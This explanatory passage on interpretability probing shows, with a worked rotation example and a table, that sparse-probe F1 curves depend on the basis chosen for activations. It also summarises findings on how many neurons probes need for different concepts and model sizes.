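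The two sets of protein features may differ in how much they reveal about the label, but curves can differ even when the information is exactly the same. Suppose a model has 100 units, and only the first carries a concept. Its value averages +2 for positive examples and −2 for negative ones, and every unit has independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Now rotate the activations so that the concept's direction is spread equally over all 100 units. No information is lost, since the rotation can be reversed. The classes are equally common, and the probe's cutoff lies halfway between their averages. Both kinds of error are then equally common, so F1 equals accuracy. With the best weights, the curves are:

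| Number of units | F1 before the rotation | F1 after the rotation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.977 | 0.579 |
| 10 | 0.977 | 0.736 |
| 50 | 0.977 | 0.921 |
| 100 | 0.977 | 0.977 |

The first curve is flat from the start. The second reaches the same F1 only with all 100 units, even with a cutoff tuned for F1, which would raise its first point to about 0.67. If the next layer reverses the rotation before doing anything else, the two models will behave identically on every input.

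Gurnee and colleagues did something similar on a real model by multiplying a layer's activations by a random matrix. For two-word phrases such as "social security", the best 50 original neurons had higher individual F1 scores than the best 50 units in the randomly mixed activations. So the concentration they found depended partly on using neurons as the units, and other ways of dividing up the same activations would have hidden it.

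The number of neurons a probe needed also varied with the concept and the size of the model. Probes for programming languages and facts about people tended to need fewer neurons in larger models, while probes for parts of speech needed about the same number in all of them. The probe for false statements kept improving until it had about 1,024 neurons, when it reached 90 percent accuracy. A curve that stopped at eight neurons would have suggested that the model had almost no information about whether a statement was false.
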